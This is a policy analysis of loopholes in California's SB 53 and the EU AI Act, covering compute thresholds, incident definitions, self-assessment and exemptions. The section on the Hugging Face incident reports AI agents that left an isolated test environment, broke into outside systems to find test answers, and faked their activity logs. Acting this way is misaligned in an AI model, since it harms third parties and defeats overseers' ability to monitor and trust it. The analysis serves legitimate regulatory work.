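SB 53's revenue threshold applies to the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. This blocks the simplest way to avoid the threshold, which is for a large technology company to move its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with little revenue. A laboratory that earns 300 million dollars still counts as large under the law if its parent earns 200 billion.

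The technology company might instead hold a large minority stake and supply all the laboratory's chips. Whether it controls the laboratory would then be a legal question that may depend on board seats and veto rights. If it does not have control, only the 300 million dollars count.

Revenue also lags behind capability. A developer that first passes 500 million dollars in 2027 becomes large in January 2028. A new laboratory that has raised several billion dollars could afford a very large training run before it has any revenue. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, tries to address this with a longer list of measures, including a valuation above 10 billion dollars, more than 1 billion dollars of capital raised for AI and more than 500 employees in AI work. A company can hold down its headcount or revenue for a year, but hiding the money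 it has raised from investors is much harder.

An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at 100 million dollars, and the legislature raised it to 500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A developer with 300 million dollars of revenue now avoids the heavier duties because the legislature chose to exempt companies of that size. The Governor of California has proposed baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make a company's size matter less but would give small companies some of the burden that the threshold now spares them.

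Whether a model meets a cost threshold depends partly on the price of compute. The vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than 100 million dollars. At the chip price in the distillation example, 10^26 FLOP costs about 139 million dollars. If the price of renting a chip fell from 2 dollars an hour to 1.40, the same training run would cost 97 million dollars, and the bill would no longer cover the model even though its capabilities were the same. A second clause covered fine-tuned versions of covered models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than 10 million dollars. This cost was to be based on the average market price of cloud compute, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Using the market price stops a company from counting a discount from its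 own cloud division, but the developer still has some control over the result because it chooses which prices to average.

### Accounting rules that would close these routes

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting compute and cost:

1. Count everything the developer spends on the technical work behind a model, including teacher models, data preparation and discarded versions.
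2. Leave out open resources that the developer obtained free from others.
3. Leave out work that serves only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Let cost and compute each trigger duties independently.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

Under the first principle, the student in the worked example would count as 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP if its developer also trained the teacher. If the developer had bought the text from an unrelated company, the teacher's compute would not count unless the regulator also included a share of the supplier's compute. To address splitting, Casper and colleagues define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership. For open releases, they suggest regulators still count anything the same developer published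 within, for example, six months before the new project began. A company could avoid this rule by waiting seven months, although that is a long time to leave a model unused in this field.

Under SB 1047, a company could avoid coverage by staying below either the compute threshold or the cost threshold. The sixth principle would make each threshold an independent trigger, so a company would have to stay below both. Casper and colleagues note that companies can substitute spending for compute, or the reverse, because machine-generated data takes a lot of compute but little money, while data from human experts takes money but no compute.

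The third principle, which exempts safety work, is riskier. It removes a reason for companies close to a threshold to skip safety training, but gives them a reason to label ordinary training as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Casper and colleagues would exempt only work that has no side effect on capability, and would require an auditable justification.

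They wrote partly in response to 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. To their knowledge, this guidance was the only public set of accounting rules at the time. They agree with the Forum that companies should be able to use approximations, but they object that the guidance would let the calculation depend on context, count only the end-to-end training of the final model, and exclude repeated calculations and discarded branches. They think a company could then move much of a project's compute into the excluded activities.

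The objection is strongest for end-to-end training, since that rule would leave out the teacher's compute. It is weaker for repeated calculations. A chip that recalculates a number to save memory adds operations without adding capability, so excluding them makes the count a better proxy for risk. Discarded branches fall in between. If a company trains ten models with 2 × 10^25 FLOP each and keeps the best, the full count is 2 × 10^26, but the model it keeps is probably much weaker than one trained with that amount in a single run. Counting all ten would prevent a company from passing off useful training as discarded runs, but it would also cover some models that the threshold was not meant to reach.

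Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to illustrate the problem. DeepSeek reported that training the model cost less than 6 million dollars. Casper and colleagues argue that the true cost was much greater, because the figure excluded the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful teacher model that DeepSeek-V3 learned from.

The published R1 cannot have been V3's teacher, because DeepSeek built it on V3's base model. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. According to its technical report, the company used an internal model from the R1 series to write some of the reasoning data for V3's later training. The 6 million dollar figure left out the cost of that internal model, which is unknown. The report also stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so DeepSeek disclosed at least part of the omission. Later in 2025, it put the cost of the additional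 training that turned V3's base into R1 at about 294,000 dollars. If the internal model cost a similar amount, it added little to the 6 million, and the uncounted research probably added far more. The example supports the first principle, but it does not show that distillation concealed most of the cost.

### Does cutting compute also cut capability?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to game because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a less capable model. A company that trains with 9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid a threshold of 10^26 escapes the duties but also gives up some of the capability that made them necessary. Heim and Koessler also want compute to serve only as a first filter that selects models for closer examination. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argues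 instead that the EU threshold gives providers a reason to optimise models to fall below it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

The two positions differ mainly in whether they assume that training methods and data stay the same. If they do, more compute tends to produce a better model, and Heim and Koessler are right that a developer who cuts compute usually gives up capability. But distillation and model expansion change the methods, and a distilled model's capability comes partly from compute that the threshold may not count. Methods also improve from year to year. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026.

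Anthropic has published evidence that this matters in practice. Its chief science officer disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). "In many cases they used considerably less", according to the passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

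Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone may miss some capable models and that compute tracks progress at the frontier less well than outsiders had expected, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms.

This is strong evidence that California's threshold is too high or measures the wrong thing, because a law on frontier models should count most of a leading company's new models as frontier models. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of its largest models, which one reply to backslashN suggests may well exceed 10^26 FLOP. But SB 53 requires no release report for a model below the threshold, however capable it is.

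This is not evidence of gaming, because using less compute saves money and Anthropic would have had good reason to train efficiently without SB 53. McCandlish also said that since June 2026 the company had recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, which he expected to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A company that had designed its models to escape the law would be unlikely to disclose this and ask legislators to close the gap. An investigator would need other evidence to show gaming, such as an unusual cluster of models just below the threshold, or products designed to stay under it, as some chips were designed to stay within US export limits.

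A narrower version of Heim and Koessler's argument still holds. In any one year, a developer that cuts compute to get below a threshold probably ends up with a less capable model, so a well-placed threshold is hard to game without giving up capability. But the threshold has to change as methods improve. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing it every three to six months. In Europe, the Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, without a new law. SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust definitions by regulation, but the legislature removed that power from the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis, so changing the threshold there now requires another bill.

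According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an early draft of SB 1047 would also have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This test would have accounted for improvements in algorithms, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, and then argue about which benchmarks to use.

### The dispute over a federal threshold

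Anthropic's proposal of 10^25 FLOP had already caused a political dispute. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had written, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language and that only a few congressional offices had received it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) includes his reply and attacks the draft as an unacceptable compromise.

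David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. On 17 October he asked whether that was "still the frontier" and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he said that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of the leading models, and that compliance costs could favour the richest laboratories over smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

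Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened the first part of this argument. If some frontier models used less than 10^26 FLOP, then 10^25 is less than a factor of ten below them. Sacks could still be right about the largest models, since a company that spends heavily on compute could plausibly reach 10^27 FLOP.

His concern about smaller companies is more serious. At the chip price in the distillation example, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about 14 million dollars, which many start-ups can afford, and the price is likely to fall. By itself, a compute threshold at that level cannot separate the largest companies from the rest. Adding a revenue threshold would exempt start-ups until their revenue reached it, and McCandlish describes the lower figure as one for large developers. But the combination would also exempt a rich laboratory with no sales.

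The size of the burden depends on how many small companies train models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a number outsiders can't easily determine. McCandlish acknowledged that labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and that publishing Anthropic's had a downside.

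## Testing incident definitions and self-assessment clauses

Once a threshold brings a developer under a law, the incident definition determines what that developer must report to the state. A reviewer can test the definition by listing its conditions and removing them one at a time, since arithmetic is little help here.

### How to test a definition

Suppose a law requires a report of any fire at a chemical plant that injures a worker. This definition has four conditions, which are a fire, a chemical plant, an injury, and a victim who works there. The reviewer drops one condition at a time and imagines the most serious event that meets the other three. Without the injury, it might be a two-day fire at a plant beside a school. Without the fire, it might be a leak of toxic gas. Without the plant, it might be a burning train full of the same chemicals, and without the worker, a fire that injures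 only the neighbours. If the law's purpose covers such an event, the reviewer has found a gap.

Real definitions are more complicated. They use defined terms that have their own conditions, which the reviewer has to work through first. They also often list alternatives, which lawyers call limbs. An event that doesn't meet one limb may still meet another, so there is a gap only if it meets none of them.

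### The four limbs of SB 53's definition

*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" under the bill. Two of them require death or bodily injury.

| Limb | Requires death or bodily injury? | A serious event it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights: someone accesses, modifies or removes a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Yes | A spy agency copies the weights but has not used them yet |
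| Catastrophe: a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm | No, since property damage can be enough | A gang steers a model through a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes | A model escapes and breaks into a company's computers |
| Deception: a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No | A model deceives an outside auditor |

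The weights are the model's trained parameters, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's controls. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model could also train away its safeguards. Yet under this part of the definition, a developer does not have to report a theft until somebody dies or is injured. If an attack followed a year later, the developer would first have to learn that the attacker had used the stolen copy. The July 2025 draft required reports of thefts that could lead to safety risks. Legislators added the injury condition on 5 September, about a week before the final vote.

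The catastrophe limb has the most hidden conditions because it relies on the definition of "catastrophic risk". That definition requires more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. It also requires the model to have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The gang in the table escapes this limb because it supervised the attack. If it had first disabled the model's safeguards, a prosecutor might argue that the model evaded its developer's control, although the gang would have been the one that evaded it.

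The result is less certain if there are fewer victims, because the wording supports two readings. Suppose terrorists kill 40 people with a nerve agent that a model helped them make. The developer could say that no catastrophic risk materialised, because the attack harmed fewer than 51 people. The state could answer that the risk was always of a larger attack and that this part of the definition requires only "harm".

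The loss-of-control limb also weakens a duty to give urgent warnings. Under the enacted text, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If an escaped model threatens a hospital's ventilators but has not yet injured anyone, there is no critical safety incident under this limb. The 24 hours would begin only after the first patient was hurt, unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the deception limb describes.

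The deception part of the definition does not require harm to anyone, but it has other conditions. The model must deceive the developer, so lying to a customer or an auditor does not count. Deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" does not count either, and the deception must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The exclusion for evaluations is sensible because developers deliberately try to get models to deceive them in tests, and a company that had to report every time a model did so would have a reason to run fewer tests. The word "this" keeps the exclusion narrow. A test of a model's chemistry knowledge is not designed to elicit deception, so deception during that test could still count.

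All four limbs also cover only models above the law's compute threshold. The law encourages developers to report incidents with other models but doesn't require it, so they wouldn't have to report even a fatal loss of control of such a model. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below the threshold.

### The Hugging Face incident

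In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. The models left a test environment that was supposed to have no connection to the internet and entered the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for the test answers. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, according to a letter to the company from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and others.

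At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local, the San Francisco news outlet for which Pho writes, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The state's answer is easy to defend on three parts of the definition. Nobody has reported that an outsider took the weights of OpenAI's models, and the known damage was far below 50 casualties or a billion dollars. OpenAI had clearly lost control of the models, but the loss of control injured no one.

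The incident more doubtfully meets the deception part of SB 53's definition. An investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that the AI agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. This part of the definition excludes evaluations, but only those that test for deception. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. Mission Local describes all of SB 53's reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation, but only the deception part has that condition.

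The dispute would then be about whether the agents demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, and the agents did both. But the risk must be of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and stealing the answers to a test is far from either. The state's reading is reasonable, but a cautious developer could have reported the incident, and its report would also have fit the law's wording.

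Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May. Mission Local writes that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

A reviewer could have predicted this result by dropping the injury condition. As early as September 2025, the San Francisco Public Press called the weakened theft provision a loophole and quoted Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, who said that theft of weights could signal a loss of control. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the restriction to incidents "that actually result in harm" among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, so legislators knowingly made it as a concession, although nobody has admitted to asking for it. Senator Wiener said he could not recall many details of the amendments,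 and his staff declined to explain who had made them. A press release on the California State Senate website still summarised the reporting duty as covering "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", without mentioning injury.

### Attempts to close the gap

Wiener now says that SB 53 does not cover the incident because it is narrower than SB 1047. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047", he told Mission Local, because that bill had several triggers. He wrote SB 1047 and has an interest in defending it, but its text supports him. It defined a reportable incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own or a developer's controls failed, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could still have argued that breaking into Hugging Face did not increase the risk of anything as grave as the bill's "critical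 harm", so the bill would probably, but not certainly, have covered the incident. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna argued that regulation belongs at the federal level.

Fifteen other states responded without relying on an AI safety law. In a letter dated 3 August 2026, the attorneys general of Iowa, Texas, Florida, Pennsylvania and eleven more states told OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They demanded that it preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and immediately stop internal evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking. None of the three states with frontier AI laws signed the letter, though California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation.

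The letter shows how general laws can apply where a specific definition doesn't. An attorney general who relies on consumer protection law doesn't have to show that an event was a "critical safety incident". But the letter alleges only possible violations, and privacy law covers the hack only to the extent that the models accessed personal data. The demand to stop the evaluations could also do harm, because developers use those tests to find out whether a model has become dangerous.

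OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. (OpenAI was rewriting its own safety framework at the time, and whether the incident had reached that framework's "Critical" level is a separate dispute.)

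This wording would cover the Hugging Face incident, and the word "could" would extend it to failed attempts. But it also has gaps. A model that destroys data instead of reading it compromises no confidential information. One that copies itself to a server anyone can rent bypasses no security controls. An attack on the developer's own computers involves no third party, though OpenAI's separate request on cybersecurity partly addresses that case. The definition closely fits the July incident, but the next serious one may look different.

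The proposal also drew an objection about competition. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, said the change would push costs onto smaller developers and could create a "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI has said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A year earlier, it had warned Newsom that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs.

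Kimura added that the protections may be needed anyway, and his company would presumably gain customers if the law required them. The burden would depend mostly on the compute threshold. When SB 53 passed, the San Francisco Public Press counted only five Bay Area companies covered by the law: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. A monitoring duty for companies of that size would not burden small start-ups. If California lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, as Anthropic has suggested for large developers, the objection would become more serious unless smaller companies stayed exempt.

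OpenAI's amendments do not appear to have become law. The legislature's session ended ten days after the request. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists two new AI auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, among the session's main results. They create a way to certify independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Newsom issued that order on 18 September. In it, he told state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the "kill switch" idea from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). In November he followed it with recommendations for mandatory standards.

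A governor's order cannot change a definition in a statute. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats", but the law requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model" each year, not the definition of "critical safety incident".

### Clauses that let a company judge itself

Even a perfect incident definition would have another weakness, because the developer is usually the first to decide whether an event meets it. Many safety rules contain such self-assessment clauses. New York City's law on hiring algorithms, for instance, leaves employers to decide whether their own software is covered. A reviewer can test any clause of this kind with four questions:

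- **Who decides?** A company's safety team may judge differently from the executive whose product launch depends on the answer.
- **On what record?** The company should have to write down its reasons at the time, including when it decides that no duty applies.
- **Who sees the record?** A regulator that must ask for a document first has to know that it exists.
- **What does a wrong answer cost?** The cost should exceed what the company gains, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices.

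SB 53's reporting duty does badly on the middle two. A developer that reports an incident must explain why it qualifies, but one that decides an incident doesn't qualify doesn't have to write anything down for the state. Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have done so, but the Office of Emergency Services only has to review reports from developers. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, outsiders will get a yearly summary that combines the incidents and names no companies.

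If that summary contains no incidents, it will be hard to tell whether none occurred, the definition excluded them, or developers broke the law by not reporting them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### The AI Act's Article 6(3) filter

The EU AI Act lets companies judge something more basic, which is whether their product is high-risk at all. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit and asylum. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is on the list, if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Any of four conditions can qualify it:

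- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment

The filter has a sensible purpose. A program that sorts job applications by date is part of a hiring process, but requiring its maker to set up a full quality management system would be wasteful. Regulators would also need a large staff to classify every such product themselves.

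Sandra Wachter objects in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) that the filter's exceptions are broad and that the providers who apply them have a stake in the outcome. One exception covers preparatory tasks, such as translating initial documents (Recital 53). In an asylum case, the initial document may be the applicant's own account of persecution, and a mistranslated date can make an honest person look like a liar, so software that only prepares the assessment may determine its result.

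In 2023, the European Parliament proposed a stronger check. A provider that thought its system posed no significant risk would have had to notify the national authority, which could have objected within three months. The final Act dropped this requirement but has other safeguards. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the applicant-ranking software from the earlier example cannot use the filter. The provider must document its assessment before it sells the system, give the document to authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The entry states which condition the provider relies on and summarises its reasons. The public can read most entries, but only authorities can see those for law enforcement, migration and asylum, so nobody outside government could check the claim about the translation software.

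An authority that suspects a provider has misclassified a system can investigate and order the provider to comply. It can fine the provider for ignoring the order or for misclassifying the system to circumvent the rules. A provider that made an honest mistake and then corrects it pays no fine for the classification.

Suppose a company with 10 million euros of turnover would have to spend 330,000 euros on a quality management system, the top CEPS estimate, and a lawyer charges 20,000 euros for a memo concluding that the filter applies. If the authority catches the company, the company must buy the system anyway and may be fined up to 300,000 euros. Even with the maximum fine, the memo saves money on average unless the chance of getting caught exceeds 49 percent, and few regulators inspect close to half of the products on a market. If the authority cannot prove that the company meant to circumvent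 the rules, there is no fine, and the memo saves money on average unless the chance exceeds 94 percent.

The chance of getting caught depends heavily on the database, since an authority cannot ask for the assessment of a product it has never heard of. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to abolish the registration duty for systems that use the filter, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to reduce the burden of EU digital rules. Providers would still have had to write the assessment, but authorities might never have seen it. The Parliament and the member states' governments kept the registration duty in the agreement they reached in May 2026. The Omnibus also postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027, so there will be little evidence before then of how often companies use the filter or how often they use it wrongly.

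### The framework a company writes for itself

Article 6(3) has the company apply a test written by someone else, whereas SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework. The developer therefore writes the test as well as applying it, and can lower its legal risk by promising less in the framework.

Supporters call this approach "trust but verify". Ziosi and others defend it in their Carnegie report as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to help by making companies disclose what they do and what they find, so that later laws can be based on evidence. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto drew a comparison with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. Some of the defenders are close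 to the law or the industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's group and helped write the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers is now at OpenAI.

The argument for trust is fairly good. In 2025 nobody knew enough to write a detailed safety standard for frontier models, and a bad one would have been hard to remove. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies and notice when one weakens a promise.

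The Hugging Face incident is a harder test of the other half of the slogan. The law was meant to produce this kind of evidence, but the public learned of the incident from the companies involved rather than through the state's reporting system. OpenAI then chose to let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May, and the two groups agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. The Carnegie report itself recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

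The state also has limited means to check a framework. A company can redact trade secrets and security details from the published version if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the law gives the government no authority to review those redactions, while SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the unredacted plans. Employees could tell the state what a framework leaves out, but the law's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, not contractors or engineers on other teams.

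An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. The audits would have checked only whether a company followed its own protocols, so a developer with an undemanding framework could have passed, as it could in Illinois.

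## Testing exemptions for open weights, research and internal use

Unlike a self-assessment clause, an exemption removes a duty from everyone who meets certain conditions, so a reviewer has to test the conditions.

Legislators usually grant an exemption in return for something. A city might waive its licence fee for free concerts in the park because the public gets to hear music without paying. A promoter could exploit this waiver by charging no admission but making everyone buy a 30-euro drinks voucher at the gate. To test an exemption, the reviewer writes down what each side is supposed to give, then looks for ways to get the exemption without giving what was expected in return. The reviewer should also look for people who keep their side of the bargain but don't get the exemption, such as a choir that sings for free but loses the waiver because it collects donations.

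The EU AI Act exempts some open-source releases, scientific research and testing before release. A model that its developer uses only in-house, or a product that never reaches Europe, may fall outside the Act even without an exemption, because the Act's scope depends on the EU market. The same test works for exemptions and for these limits on scope.

### Open weights

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Act's recitals justify lighter duties for open-source AI on the grounds that it contributes to research, innovation and economic growth. Developers have less paperwork in return for giving the public a model it can inspect, run and improve.

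Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency duties for products such as chatbots. Applicant-ranking software is high-risk, so publishing its code does not exempt it. For general-purpose models, Article 53(2) lifts the duties to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to inform businesses that build on the model, and Article 54 excuses open-source providers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. The provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because a model's weights do not reveal which books it was trained on.

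The exemption in Article 53(2) doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Publishing a model can partly replace a technical description of it, but not a test of whether it helps people make a nerve agent. Mistakes in a published model are also permanent, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission when they develop one and take steps to make it safe and secure, whether or not they publish the weights.

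The exemption is therefore less valuable than it sounds. It doesn't help a company whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and it saves a company below that threshold only two sets of documents and perhaps a representative's fee. Those savings are a poor reason to give away a valuable model. Pretending to be open makes more sense for a company that wants to publish its weights anyway but keep some control over who uses them.

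### Which licences and payments disqualify a model

Yew and colleagues objected in June 2025 that the Act never defines a free and open-source licence. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models filled much of that gap a month later. They require a free and open-source licence, no monetisation, and public access to the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that the guidelines do not bind the courts, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

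The licence must let people obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, restricts use by companies with more than a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. A provider may require credit and include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

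A provider can also fail the payment test without charging for the model itself. Under the guidelines, a provider monetises the model if users have to buy support to make it work, or if they can access it only through a platform that charges them or shows them advertising. Taking users' personal data in return for access generally counts too. Optional paid support does not count, so a company can give the model away and sell support to customers who want it.

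Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, does not qualify under the guidelines because it includes a restriction based on the number of users. Meta released this family of models in 2024 and called it open source. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. This clause disqualifies the licence even though it affects only a few of Meta's largest rivals.

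Critics call such terms "open-washing", meaning that a company claims the name and advantages of open source without making its model fully open. The clause is not evidence that Meta gamed the AI Act, because Meta had already used it for Llama 2 in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act. Calling a model open source in an advertisement is also not a claim to the legal exemption. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so no licence could have qualified it for the exemption in Article 53(2).

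Some other tactics that Yew and colleagues list would be harder to catch with a licence test. A company could publish a model under a free licence that only a handful of firms have the hardware to run, or leave out the safety classifiers that a business would need to use it lawfully. However, large models are expensive for everyone to run, including their makers, so high running costs alone do not suggest bad faith. Yew and colleagues also worry about "AI dumping", in which a dominant company gives models away to destroy the market for its competitors' products. Competition law seems a better remedy for this, since the concern is about competition and the public does receive the model.

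There is a good case for keeping the exemption. Outsiders can test an open model without asking its developer, and they may find problems that a confidential document would not reveal. Small research groups that have no compliance staff might stop publishing if every release required a technical file. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act already threatens researchers, who may become liable when they publish models and code alongside their papers on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, as they routinely do. A stricter definition of openness would probably hurt small groups more than it would hurt Meta, which can pay lawyers to write a compliant licence.

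### Scientific research

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that someone develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This spares researchers from rules written for products, and the public gains knowledge from their work. The word "sole" blocks the simplest abuse, which is to claim the exemption for a chatbot while selling subscriptions to it. Recital 25 also separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which gets no exemption once the resulting system is in use, but the Act doesn't define either kind.

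Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, for the missing definitions of scientific and product-oriented research. REACH treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. Pistillo draws two criteria from these definitions, scale and purpose. A small model deliberately trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would count as scientific research on both criteria. A system that finds ways to use a company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

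Neither scale nor purpose is a reliable criterion by itself, as Pistillo acknowledges. CERN's particle accelerator is enormous and still science, and the EU's data protection law does not mention scale in describing scientific research. Purpose is hard to pin down because a discovery can become useful later. Suppose a company builds a system solely to study how neural networks learn, and the system discovers a better training method. Article 2(6) exempts such systems "including their output", so the company could argue that the discovery is exempt too, then use it to train its next commercial model. The commercial model would still have to comply, but the system that discovered the training method might never face a risk assessment.

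Yew and colleagues describe a cruder version, in which a company moves work into its research department while knowing that data or models will probably "leak" into products. They call this wilful blindness. An inspector could test for it by tracing where a product's datasets and code came from, although companies with a lot of data often struggle to do that themselves. Yew and colleagues also count secret research as a misuse of the exemption, and some scholars see an ethical duty to publish. But the Act does not require companies to publish in order to qualify, so a company that keeps its experiments secret is not clearly misusing the exemption.

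### Testing before release

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. This lets developers look for faults before they harm anyone, but the tests should stay in the laboratory. The Act states this condition only partly. It does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", which it defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A model that breaks out of a simulated environment does not fit this definition well.

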